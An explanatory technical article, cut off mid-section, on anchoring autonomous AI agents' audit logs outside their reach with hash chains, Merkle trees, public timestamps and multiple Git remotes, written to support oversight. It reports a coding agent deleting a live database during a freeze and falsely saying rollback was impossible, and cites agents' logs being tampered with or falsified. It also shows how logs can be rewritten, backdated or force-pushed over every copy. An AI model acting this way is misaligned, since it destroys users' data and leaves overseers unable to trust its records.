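# Externally Anchored Audit Trails for Autonomous AI Agents: Multiple Remotes, Content-Addressed Storage and Public Timestamps

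## What does it mean to anchor an agent's records outside its reach?

An audit trail is a chronological record from which someone can later reconstruct what a system did. For an autonomous AI agent (a language model that works towards a goal by running software tools in a loop), the trail typically holds the commands the agent ran, their results and any human approvals. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent) usually keeps this trail on its own machines, which the agent can often write to as well. External anchoring puts a copy of the trail, or a short fingerprint of it, with an outside party, so that a later change to the trail shows up as a mismatch. The cryptography is standard and much older than AI agents.

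### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts apps from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a "code and action freeze" that should have ruled out any change to live systems. When Lemkin questioned it in the chat, the agent generated replies saying that it had run unauthorised commands and that a rollback would not work. The rollback claim was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

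Much of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's chat messages. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, and doubted that "production" was the right word for a quickly built test project. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* relays his further complaint that the agent had earlier made up data and reports to hide bugs. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent's claim to have deleted the database was wrong and that he should have challenged it. This is hard to reconcile with Masad's post, unless Lemkin meant only that the data was not permanently lost.

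None of these reports alleges that anyone altered a log. But suppose the data had stayed lost, the customer wanted compensation, and the operator said a person had approved the command. If the only log sat on a server that both the agent and the operator could write to, an entry recording an approval at 16:02 would be weak evidence, because either of them could have added it at 18:00.

Records can also be lost without bad intent, because a rollback meant to repair damage can also rewind the conversation in which the damage happened. Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack in 2025, described a rollback that discards both later database changes and the later AI conversation. In Replit's current documentation, rolling back the database is optional, but a rollback still returns the agent's conversations to the chosen checkpoint. A user can roll forward again, at least until new changes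 move the later checkpoints onto an alternate branch.

Deletions of this kind have continued. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes.

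### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from one word to a whole disk, into 64 hexadecimal digits. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes the beginning to 185f8db3 and changes the rest as well. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who has only the hash can later check whether a file is byte-for-byte identical to the original.

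A digital signature ties data to a private key, which the signer holds while publishing a matching public key. If the recorder (the software that captures the agent's actions and writes them to the log) signs the entry "16:02 delete table customers", anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one letter of the entry has changed. But the signature doesn't prove when the entry was signed. An operator who holds the private key can sign a different entry next week, backdate it to 16:02 today, and it will still pass the check.

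In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Take three entries and write H for the hash function:

- Entry 1: "16:00 freeze begins". Its hash is h₁ = H(entry 1).
- Entry 2: "16:02 delete table customers", together with h₁. Its hash is h₂ = H(entry 2).
- Entry 3: "16:05 agent reports to user", together with h₂. Its hash is h₃ = H(entry 3).

If somebody changes entry 1, its hash no longer matches the copy of h₁ inside entry 2. The last hash, h₃, therefore commits to all three entries. But anybody who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all three hashes in a fraction of a second, leaving a consistent chain.

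A Merkle tree commits to a batch of entries and lets a person check one without seeing the others. With four entries a, b, c and d, the recorder hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair-hashes together. The final hash is the Merkle root. To show that c belongs to the batch, the operator hands over c, the hash of d and the pair-hash of a and b, and the checker recomputes the root. Those two hashes are the inclusion proof. For a batch of a million entries, the proof needs only about twenty hashes.

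All of this can run on the operator's own server, but then it proves nothing against the operator. To serve as evidence against the operator, h₃ or the Merkle root has to be sent to someone else. An anchor is a hash of the log's state stored where neither the agent nor the operator can change it. One can test a proposed anchor by listing every password, key and administrative right that the agent and the operator hold. If any of them lets its holder replace the outside copy, the anchor is still within their reach.

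Operators usually anchor entries in batches, called epochs. Until an entry is anchored, someone can rewrite it undetected, and this period is called the compromise window. If an agent writes one entry a second, the window lasts up to 100 seconds with epochs of 100 entries and up to almost 17 minutes with epochs of 1,000.

### Who might alter the records, and how

The agent itself is the first party to guard against, because it often has the most direct access to its records. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found that most agents write to a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, and they tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested. Falsification does not always require an outside attacker. In OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation, Redwood Research found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts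 it reviewed.

The operator has administrator rights, usually holds the signing keys, and may have money or reputation at stake in the outcome. Ordinary monitoring products for agents do not guard against a dishonest operator, because their makers assume the operator wants to find bugs and has no reason to falsify its own logs. An intruder breaks into the machine at some point, gains whatever rights the agent or operator had there, and wants to cover the traces. A storage provider can lose the copies it holds for others, refuse to hand them over, restore an old version, or give different customers different versions. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* assumes that nobody trusts the log-keeper. Auditors check it by repeatedly demanding proof that old entries are still there and that today's log is consistent with the one they saw before.

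These roles can overlap. A cloud company that runs its own agents and stores their logs in its own data centres is both operator and storage provider, so a second copy in another of its data centres adds no protection against the company itself.

Whoever the adversary is, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, count four things it can do to a log:

- Edit: change an entry, for example from "approval: none" to "approval: given".
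- Delete: remove entries from the middle of the log or cut off its end.
- Reorder: move an approval that came after the deletion to a place before it.
- Equivocate: keep two versions that share a beginning and then diverge, and show one to the customer and the other to the insurer.

Researchers tested edits, deletions, reorderings and equivocation on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, at ten positions each. With a plain log, their checking program detected nothing. With a hash chain, it caught every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry stores a hash to check it against. Merkle batches allowed it to catch those changes too. None of these methods detected equivocation, because each branch of a forked log is internally consistent. Comparison with a root anchored elsewhere exposed it in all ten cases.

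The scores for the chain and the Merkle batches assume an attacker who changes an entry and leaves the later hashes alone, so they overstate the protection against a malicious operator. An operator with write access to everything could recompute the chain and reseal the batches, and the log would pass every internal check. A checker could then detect edits, deletions and reorderings, like equivocation, only by comparing the log with something the operator could not rewrite.

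### Six properties that people run together

In the database dispute, the terms "tamper-proof" and "verifiable" would cover at least six different qualities of a record, though vendors and their customers tend to use them as if they described only one.

| Property | The question in the dispute | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Has this entry changed since the operator anchored it? | The anchor |
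| Existence by a given time | Did this entry exist before the customer complained? | The anchor, if its date is reliable |
| Order | Did the approval come before the deletion? | Sequence numbers and a hash chain |
| Availability | Can the investigator still obtain the entry? | Copies with parties who will hand them over |
| Completeness | Did the recorder capture everything the agent did? | Control over every route by which the agent can act |
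| Truth | Did the thing that the entry describes happen? | Evidence from outside the log |

Anchoring bears directly on the first two, though it supports only a modest claim even there. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a one-sided limit, in which an anchor shows that the hash existed no later than the time of the anchor. The event behind the hash may be much older, and an operator who invents a record today can still get a valid anchor with today's date, but not one with last month's.

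The order of entries comes from how the recorder builds the log. If the entries carry sequence numbers and form a chain, the anchor fixes that sequence in place along with the rest of the log. If several agents anchor their entries separately, the anchors' arrival order may reflect batching and network delay, and Brömme warns against inferring the order of the work from it.

Anchoring does not keep a log available, because nobody can rebuild an entry from its 32-byte hash. If the operator loses the log and no other copy exists, the anchor shows little more than that a log existed. Anchoring does not ensure completeness either. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their design, which guarantees the integrity of events that reach the recorder. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to protect.

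Truth is the property a hash is least able to establish. Brömme describes a compromised logging system that suppresses a real exchange between agents and anchors a harmless substitute. The Replit chat is a simpler example. If somebody had anchored that conversation as it happened, the agent's message that a rollback would not work would now be an authentic, correctly dated and unaltered record of a false statement. The record would still have been useful because it would have established what advice Lemkin received and when, but it would not have been evidence about the database.

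### Why a locked folder in the operator's own account is not enough

Many organisations already have write-once storage, which prevents a file from being overwritten or deleted for a set period. *Locking objects with Object Lock*, AWS's guide to Amazon's version, describes two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete a locked file. Amazon's web console sends the override instruction by default, so an ordinary click on "delete" works for such a user. In compliance mode, no user can delete the file or shorten the lock, including the root user, the master login for the whole account. The only way to delete the file before the lock expires is to delete the account.

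This is good protection against many intruders, and against the agent too, provided that the agent has no authority to close accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit, where the operator is checking its own agents and has no wish to deceive itself.

An outsider in a dispute with the operator is in a weaker position. The operator chose the lock's mode and length, and can delete the file once the lock expires. It can also close the account and lose everything in it, which may be worthwhile if the log is damaging enough. The lock covers only one version of a file, so the operator can upload a new version under the same name or add a delete marker, which hides the old version from ordinary view but leaves it in storage. An auditor who requests the full version history will find the old version, but the auditor depends on the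 operator for access. The operator can also keep a different log in a second account, under an equally strict lock that Amazon enforces just as faithfully, and show that one instead.

For these reasons Brömme holds that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain may provide evidence of tampering but does not by itself remove the need to trust the operator. A hash stored outside that domain solves part of this problem. If the account disappears, the hash remains, and the operator has to explain why it cannot produce the matching log. If a second log turns up, its hash will differ from the anchored one.

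It would be a mistake to conclude that hashes make write-once storage unnecessary. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, observed in 1998 that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. It can only guarantee that somebody detects the deletion. Prevention takes hardware that cannot erase, and their examples run from write-once discs to a paper printout. (They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for exactly this purpose.)

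### Before and after a compromise

The same paper describes a limit that also applies to later work on agent logs. Schneier and Kelsey considered an untrusted machine, U, that keeps a log and only occasionally contacts a trusted machine, T. One of their examples was an electronic wallet that connects to a bank. The two machines start with a shared secret key, A₀. U authenticates each new entry with the current key, then replaces that key with its hash and erases the old one. In simplified form, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).

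An intruder who seizes U just after entry number t finds only the next key, Aₜ₊₁. Because the hash is one-way, he cannot work out the earlier keys or forge replacements for the entries they protect. He can delete old entries, but T will notice at the next contact. After the seizure, the intruder controls what U writes, and no security measure can make those entries trustworthy. The journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), keeps the aim of protecting entries written before a compromise.

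In their scheme, anyone who knows A₀ can compute every later key and forge the entire log, so the agent's operator must not act as T. An anchor needs no such secret, because its security depends on where the hash is stored. However, anchoring protects only entries recorded up to the last anchor before a compromise. An attacker can still rewrite entries that the recorder wrote before the break-in but had not yet anchored. More frequent anchoring shortens the gap between the last anchor and the compromise, but Bindschaedler and colleagues, who adopt the Schneier and Kelsey limit for their own design, state that it never removes the gap.

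The limit is harder to apply when the suspect is the operator, or the agent from its first day. Records made before an intruder arrives are honest, but a dishonest operator may never have kept honest records, and Crosby and Wallach assume in their threat model that nobody knows when the log-keeper turns bad. Anchoring then only makes the operator commit to one version of events early, before it knows which version will suit it. In the imagined dispute, an operator that anchors every 100 seconds and wants to insert an approval for the deletion has to do so within 100 seconds, quite possibly before anybody has noticed that the database is gone. If the operator is ready to lie by then, the false entry will carry a valid anchor like any other.

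## How is an agent's activity reduced to one hash?

An anchor holds 32 bytes, while a busy agent can fill several megabytes of log in a day. The recorder gets from one to the other in six steps:

1. It captures an action as a structured event.
2. It writes the event as an exact sequence of bytes.
3. It hashes those bytes.
4. It puts the hash of the previous event into the new one, which makes a chain.
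5. It collects a batch of events and computes their Merkle root.
6. It hashes that root together with the previous epoch's result. The outcome is the epoch root, and this is the value the operator anchors.

Bindschaedler and colleagues implemented all six steps in the Agent Flight Recorder, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python, and measured the overhead of each layer.

### What goes into an event

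The Flight Recorder sits between the agent and its tools and intercepts each call. For every action it fills in eight fields, which would look roughly like this in the imagined dispute over a deleted customer table:

| Field | What it holds | In the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Delete the table "customers" |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | "Destructive command": ask a person |
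| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what prompt they saw | None |
| Execution | The command that ran, with its exact parameters | DROP TABLE customers |
| Effects | The return value, change or error | Table removed |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents the agent had retrieved, earlier tool outputs, and the environment | Production |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent software, tools and add-ons | Hash of the installed version |
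| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | No other agent involved |

Because intent and execution have separate fields, an investigator can see whether the tool ran something other than what the model proposed. If the approval field holds only a name, the operator can enter any name, so Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to that particular action. They leave the model's written reasoning out of the record, partly because its form varies between providers and partly because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

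Separate fields also make the log easier to search. The researchers planted an incident in which a malicious instruction in a document misled an agent, then looked for the relevant policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a lookup by field returned just the correct one. But the researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and they compared against plain JSON logging, so the advantage over a mature logging product may be much smaller.

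An event's full content, called the payload, can be long and sensitive, so the recorder stores it separately. If the operator wants to disclose events one at a time, the recorder encrypts each payload under its own key. The chain and the tree use a short event record that contains an ID, a sequence number, the payload's hash, the previous record's hash and a few unencrypted fields such as the tool's name. An auditor can therefore check that an event is in its place without reading its payload.

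### Two spellings of one event

Most logs use JSON, a text format that allows many spellings of the same data. These two lines describe the same event:

```
{"tool": "db.delete", "table": "customers", "rows": 1200}
{"rows":1.2e3,"table":"customers","tool":"db.delete"}
```

A program that reads either line gets the same three facts. But SHA-256 works on bytes, and the two lines differ in order, spacing and number format, so their hashes differ too. If the recorder hashes the first line and a database later exports the event as the second, the auditor's hash will not match, and the log will look altered although nobody changed it. False alarms like this also help a dishonest operator, who can blame a real mismatch on formatting.

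The remedy is a canonical form, in which each event has exactly one permitted spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define one for JSON; the specification is also known as RFC 8785. A program removes the spaces between items, writes numbers and text the way JavaScript does, sorts the named fields at every level (leaving lists in their original order) and encodes the result in UTF-8, the usual byte encoding for text. So 4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002. Both lines above turn into

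```
{"rows":1200,"table":"customers","tool":"db.delete"}
```

and produce the same hash.

RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision value, which cannot hold all large integers exactly. The account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 become the same number, so somebody could change one to the other without changing the hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Their scheme also does not normalize Unicode text, so an "é" stored as one character and an "é" stored as "e" plus an accent look identical on screen but hash differently.

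Bindschaedler and colleagues instead use CBOR, a compact binary relative of JSON. Like JSON, it allows several encodings of the same data unless the programmer restricts it. Bormann (2025), in *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)*, explains the three restrictions that make it deterministic: use the shortest encoding that preserves each value, state the length of every item at its start, and sort the entries of each map by their encoded keys. Large integers stay exact. But CBOR treats whole numbers and decimals as different types, so it encodes 1 and 1.0 differently, whereas RFC 8785 writes both as 1. If one program records a row count as a whole number and another records it as a decimal, the hashes will differ. Bormann therefore leaves each application to decide how to represent its data before encoding it.

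Bindschaedler and colleagues say that deterministic CBOR also removes the Unicode problem. This seems overstated, since none of the three restrictions converts one form of "é" into the other. A recorder can avoid most of these difficulties by storing the exact bytes it hashed and giving them to auditors.

### A tree small enough to work by hand

Nobody computes SHA-256 by hand, but a toy function can show how the steps fit together. To combine two numbers x and y, take 7x + 3y and keep the last two digits. Call this T(x, y). (It offers no security, because anyone can find other inputs with the same result.)

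Say the first epoch has three events, whose hashes are 12 for the start of the freeze, 45 for the deletion and 83 for the agent's report to the user. Three leaves do not form pairs, so the Flight Recorder duplicates the last one:

- T(12, 45) = 84 + 135 = 219, which leaves 19.
- T(83, 83) = 581 + 249 = 830, which leaves 30.
- T(19, 30) = 133 + 90 = 223, which leaves 23.

The Merkle root is 23. The inclusion proof for the deletion consists of 12 and 30, because an auditor who already has 45 can use them to rebuild the root.

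The epoch root then ties each batch to the one before. Bindschaedler and colleagues define it as

R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})

where M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t and || means joining two values end to end. The first epoch has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes take its place. In the toy version, R₀ = T(23, 0) = 61 after dropping the first digit of 161. If the next epoch's Merkle root is 40, then R₁ = T(40, 61) = 463, which leaves 63. The operator anchors 61 and later 63.

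Now someone rewrites the deletion entry, changing its hash from 45 to 46, and recomputes every hash that depends on it. The Merkle root becomes 44, R₀ becomes 08 and R₁ becomes 04. The new log is internally consistent, but the anchored values are still 61 and 63.

Each epoch root depends on all the earlier ones, so if a network failure causes an operator to miss an anchor, the next anchor can cover both epochs, though the compromise window is longer. Removing a whole epoch is also detectable, because nobody can reproduce the next epoch root without it.

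For an epoch of 100 events, pairing reduces the number of hashes from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. That takes seven steps, so the inclusion proof contains seven hashes, or 7 × 32 = 224 bytes. Without a tree, the operator would have to supply the hashes of the other 99 events, or 3,168 bytes. The auditor can compute M_t with the seven hashes, but also needs R_{t-1} to compute the anchored value R_t. Including R_{t-1} adds 32 bytes to the proof, unless the auditor reads it from the previous anchor.

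### How a root can fit two different logs

The toy epoch had the events 12, 45 and 83, and its root was 23. An epoch with four events, 12, 45, 83 and 83, has the same root, because the Flight Recorder duplicates an odd leaf. If the last event were a payment, an auditor could not tell from the root alone whether the agent paid once or twice. The sequence numbers in the event records would distinguish the two cases, provided the auditor's software checks them.

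*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), also known as RFC 6962, specifies public logs of website certificates and avoids the problem by never duplicating a leaf. It splits a list of n entries at the largest power of two below n and treats each part as its own tree. Three leaves split into two and one, so the toy root would be T(19, 83) = 382, which reduces to 82, while four leaves would still give 23. A list of 100 splits into 64 and 36, and the 36 into 32 and 4, so a proof for any of the last four entries needs only four hashes.

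Laurie and colleagues also put a marker byte in front of everything they hash: 00 before an entry and 01 before a pair of hashes. This prevents anyone from passing off an inner node of the tree as an entry. An inner node is the hash of its two children joined together, which make 64 bytes. Without the markers, a dishonest operator could present those 64 bytes as an entry, and they would hash to the same value as the node. A log of four events could then pass for a log of two with the same root. With the markers, the 64 bytes hash to a different value when they are presented as an entry. A later specification has replaced the 2013 text, but the documentation of a Go software package on pkg.go.dev (2025) still lists the same two bytes.

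Bindschaedler and colleagues don't describe such markers. Their verifier would probably reject the forged event anyway, since 64 bytes of hash output are very unlikely to form a valid event record. But this only works if the verifier parses the record as well as hashing it. Adding a one-byte marker to each hash input would remove that requirement.

### What the layers cost, and what they caught

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of each layer by running five configurations, each adding to the one before. They generated synthetic logs of up to 10,000 events, about 15% of them concurrent, and repeated the timing 30 times on one Apple computer. They ran each tampering test once.

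| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + eight fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| + Merkle batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
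| + anchoring | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system thus takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event in total, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. This increase hardly matters next to a tool call that reads a disk or waits for a network. The chain seems to add only one byte, although a SHA-256 hash takes 32, presumably because the configuration without a chain already reserves the space. The 99th percentile is far higher because every hundredth event closes an epoch. The recorder then has to build the tree and, in the full system, prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. A production system could do this work in the background. The 30 milliseconds do not include sending the transaction.

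The researchers also replayed five runs of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes bugs in software, with a total of 38 real events. The full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. This supports the claim of low overhead, but the runs averaged fewer than eight events, and the paper is about agents that take thousands of actions. The runs also contained only shell commands, file edits and file reads. The approval and delegation fields, which would probably decide a dispute, have so far held only invented data.

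The chain's 90% detection rate reflects the choice of ten test positions, one of which was the log's unprotected last event. The same weakness would have produced a rate of 99.99% if each of the 10,000 events had been tampered with in turn. The 100% rate for Merkle batches depended on the 10,000 events dividing exactly into 100 epochs, which put the last event in a sealed batch. A running agent usually has an unfinished epoch, and its newest event would be as exposed as with the bare chain.

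The attackers in the edit, deletion and reordering tests did not recompute the later hashes, but doing so takes very little time. An operator who changes event 5,000 has to recompute the chain for about 5,000 events, which takes a quarter of a second at 48 microseconds each, and reseal about fifty epochs, which takes a fifth of a second at four milliseconds each. The result is a valid log that shares its first 4,999 events with the original and then diverges. This is a fork, so the last column is the relevant one for a competent attacker, and it shows that only the anchored configuration detects forks.

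In the fork test, the researchers recorded the second branch with a separate recorder. With SHA-256, it was almost certain that this branch's epoch roots would differ from the anchored ones, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The result also assumes that the auditor knows which anchors belong to the operator and that the fork begins before the last anchor.

### Proposed record formats

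Auditors could use the same software for many agents if recorders shared a format. At least three people proposed one in 2026, in individual Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that one person submits to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). None is a standard. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) builds on SCITT, an IETF architecture in which an independent party keeps a log of signed statements. Its only version so far expired on 15 October 2026. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) was first published in March, and its second version, published in August, is valid until February 2027. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a format similar to Emirdag's, also with canonical JSON, signatures and a hash chain.

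Emirdag's chain has two formulas:

C_n = H(payload_n)

L_n = H(C_n || L_{n-1} || time_n || agent name)

Here H is SHA-256, C_n is the content hash of record n, and L_n is its chain hash. The draft allots 32 bytes to each of the two hashes and 8 to the time, and it puts the agent's name after its length in 4 bytes. The input for an agent called "payment-bot" is therefore 87 bytes. Since the formula includes the time and name, an auditor can check who acted and when without seeing the payload. The sequence number is not in the formula, but the operator's signature and a receipt from the independent party both cover it.

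To verify a record, an auditor hashes the payload, recomputes the chain hash, checks the signature and confirms that the sequence number is one higher than the last. The auditor hashes the payload bytes as they stand, because re-encoding them could change the hash. The payload includes the time at which the independent party admitted the record. The draft describes this field as empty until admission, so filling it in after the payload has been hashed would change the payload and break its hash.

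Sharif uses a single formula, in which each record stores the hash of the whole previous record:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))

JCS is the canonical form defined in RFC 8785, and "hex" means writing the hash in hexadecimal digits. An auditor has to put each record into canonical form again before hashing it. The sample log in the draft can't be used to test this because its hashes are placeholders. For example, the value given as one previous record's hash begins with the same digits as the SHA-256 hash of the character "3".

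| | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Emirdag | Sharif |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a record | Every step the recorder intercepts | Payments, contracts, access to regulated data, decisions about people, changes that are hard to undo | Tool calls and responses, decisions, delegations, escalations, errors, starts and stops |
| Canonical form | Deterministic CBOR | RFC 8785 JSON, wrapped in CBOR | RFC 8785 JSON |
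| Signature on each record | Not part of the design | Required | Optional |
| Model's reasoning | Left out | Optional hash | Optional hash |
| Merkle tree | One per epoch | None | None |
| One chain for each | Recorder | Agent | Session |

Without a tree, proving that an early record belongs to the log's latest state requires every link between them. In Emirdag's format, each link needs at least a content hash and a time, or 40 bytes, so 99 later records would take almost 4,000 bytes, compared with 224 for a tree. Emirdag instead relies on the receipt that the independent party signs for each record, and considers it equivalent to a Merkle inclusion proof. The receipt is shorter than the chain, but it does not by itself connect the record to the current log.

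Sharif's first version allowed the recorder to write every record after the action, and a log made that way could not show that a policy check had happened first. The second version fixes this serious gap by requiring each record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. The recorder must write the record of a refused decision beforehand. The new version also allows an outside timestamp on a record, which partly addresses Bindschaedler and colleagues' complaint that the first version had no external anchoring.

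Sharif's format records a tool call's parameters only as a hash. In the database dispute, the record would show that the agent had called a database tool, but someone would need a copy of the command, kept elsewhere, to prove that it was a deletion. At the end of a session, the recorder also computes one hash over all the earlier record hashes, which Sharif advises storing in a separate system. If this is the only anchor, the compromise window lasts for the whole session, which could be a full day.

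### Why parallel agents have to queue

The Flight Recorder, Emirdag's format and Sharif's format all put events in a strict order, which creates a bottleneck when an agent does several things at once. A recorder cannot finish record 501 until it has the hash of record 500, so if ten tool calls return together, nine must wait to be recorded.

The wait depends on what the recorder does for each record. At 48 microseconds per event, the Flight Recorder's single queue could handle about 20,000 events a second. If it also stopped for 30 milliseconds to close each epoch, the rate would fall to roughly 2,900. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds for a signed record, or 500 a second. Emirdag lets the operator either run the queue or have the independent party assign the sequence numbers. The second option requires a network round trip for every record. If each trip takes 50 milliseconds, the chain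 can grow by only 20 records a second.

The delay often affects only the log, and the agent keeps working. But for AI systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent. Such an agent has to wait its turn in the queue before acting, and each action needs a second record afterwards.

A queue can also put events in an order that never existed. Emirdag's recorder adds simultaneous actions as they arrive, so the chain may place one before another only because its message was faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the recorder label such events as a concurrent group, so that an auditor doesn't infer cause and effect from their positions. In Sharif's format, late arrival can make an unaltered log fail verification, because timestamps must never go backwards. The recorder therefore has to hold events back long enough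 to sort them, for example when an event from 16:02:00.100 arrives after one from 16:02:00.105.

Separate chains relieve the bottleneck. Emirdag gives each agent its own chain, and Sharif requires a new session for each parallel path and a record in the parent session that names it. But an operator could replace the entire child session with another under the same name, and the parent's chain would still verify. The Flight Recorder's delegation field instead holds the hash of the parent event, which shows that the child's record was written after the request.

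One anchor can still cover many chains if the operator makes the latest hash of each chain a leaf in a shared Merkle tree. With fifty agents, this adds six hashes, or 192 bytes, to a proof. The anchor fixes the order of each agent's own records, but it does not fix the order of records from two agents in the same epoch unless a record of one contains a hash from the other.

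## What does copying a Git repository to several providers protect against?

Git is the version-control system that most programmers use to keep the history of a project's files. Coding agents already use it, so committing the log to a Git repository and pushing it to two or three hosting companies is probably the easiest way to get copies off the operator's machines. The copies protect well against loss because each one contains the whole log, not just a hash, so an investigator can still read it after the operator's server is gone. How well they protect against rewriting depends on who can change them, and Git makes it easy to change all of them at once.

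### Blobs, trees, commits and branches

Git stores data as objects and names each object by its hash. Chacon (2026), in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, describes it as a database in which the hash is the key and the content is the value. Three types of object matter for a log:

- A blob holds the contents of one file. If the file contains "hello" and a line break, its name begins with ce01362 on every computer, because Git hashes the same bytes each time (the contents plus a short header giving the type and length).
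- A tree is a directory listing, with the name, file mode and hash of each file or subdirectory.
- A commit holds the hash of one tree, the hash of the previous commit (its parent), the names of an author and a committer, two dates and a message. A merge has more than one parent.

Suppose the recorder in the imagined dispute keeps its log in one file and commits it after every event. If somebody later changes one letter of the 16:02 entry, the blob, its tree and its commit all get new hashes. Commits form a hash chain, so every later commit gets a new hash too. Anyone who saved the latest commit's 40-digit hexadecimal hash can use it to check the entire history.

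A branch has no such protection. The branch "main" is a name that points to one commit, and Git updates it whenever someone adds a commit. Someone can rewrite the log by building a second series of commits and pointing "main" at the last one. The old commits still exist unaltered, but people who clone the repository no longer receive them. Git's routine clean-up deletes objects that nothing refers to, by default once they are two weeks old, though hosting companies set their own schedules.

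Developers often rewrite history to tidy up their work, and the tools for doing so are improving. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that the first preview of Git 2.98 has a command that squashes a range of commits into one and replays the later commits on top. The same family of commands now signs the commits it rewrites if the user has turned signing on. A log may therefore have been rewritten even if every commit in it has a valid signature.

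The dates in a commit prove nothing, because the committer sets them. This command, run at 18:00, produces a commit dated 16:02:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-11-03T16:02:00Z" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-11-03T16:02:00Z" \
git commit -m "Approval for table deletion"
```

A signature would cover the false date too. The hosting company's record of when the commit arrived is better evidence, if the company kept it and will hand it over. Otherwise, an investigator needs an outside timestamp.

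### Pushing to three hosts

A remote is a copy of the repository on another server, to which the recorder pushes new commits. Three remotes take six commands:

```
git remote add a https://host-a.example/acme/agent-log.git
git remote add b https://host-b.example/acme/agent-log.git
git remote add c https://host-c.example/acme/agent-log.git
git push a main
git push b main
git push c main
```

Each push uploads the objects the server lacks and then requests an update to that server's "main" pointer. The three pushes are separate, so one can fail while the others succeed. The recorder has to check each result and retry any push that failed. An entry stays in the compromise window until it reaches a host where neither the agent nor the operator can replace it.

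The recorder could push after every event, but a busy agent might produce events faster than the host can accept pushes. Nesbitt summarises a GitHub engineering post, which said that each write locked the whole repository during a 25-millisecond round trip between regions. That would limit a repository to about 40 writes a second. GitHub is moving to a separate lock for each branch, but this helps little when the whole log is on one branch. Pushing every minute, or every 100 events, stays far below the limit in most cases.

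### How one rewrite reaches every copy

Git normally accepts a push only if the new commit descends from the one the branch points to now. Programmers call such an update a fast-forward. But the sender's own copy of Git makes this check, and the sender can skip it:

```
git push --force a main
```

A force push replaces the remote's branch history, and a Git server with default settings accepts it. If the agent's machine holds credentials for all three hosts, one force push to each is enough to rewrite every copy.

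Automatic mirroring can spread damage to the backups even if the agent never runs a command against them. The command "git push --mirror" force-updates every changed branch on the remote and tries to delete every branch that no longer exists locally. If an agent rewrites "main" in the evening, a nightly mirror job overwrites the backup's "main" too. Deleting "main" would usually do less damage, because a Git server with default settings refuses to delete its default branch. A copy made with "git clone --mirror" pulls from the source instead, and by default each update overwrites the copy's branches with whatever the source now has. An agent that changes the source therefore damages this copy at the next update, without needing a key to the backup.

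A hosting company's internal copies do not help either. According to GitHub's post, the company keeps five replicas of a repository, and for most repositories two of them are on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The replicas protect against a failed disk or data centre, but when GitHub accepts a force push, it applies the change to all five.

### Making a host refuse

Someone who runs their own Git server can turn on two settings:

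```
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
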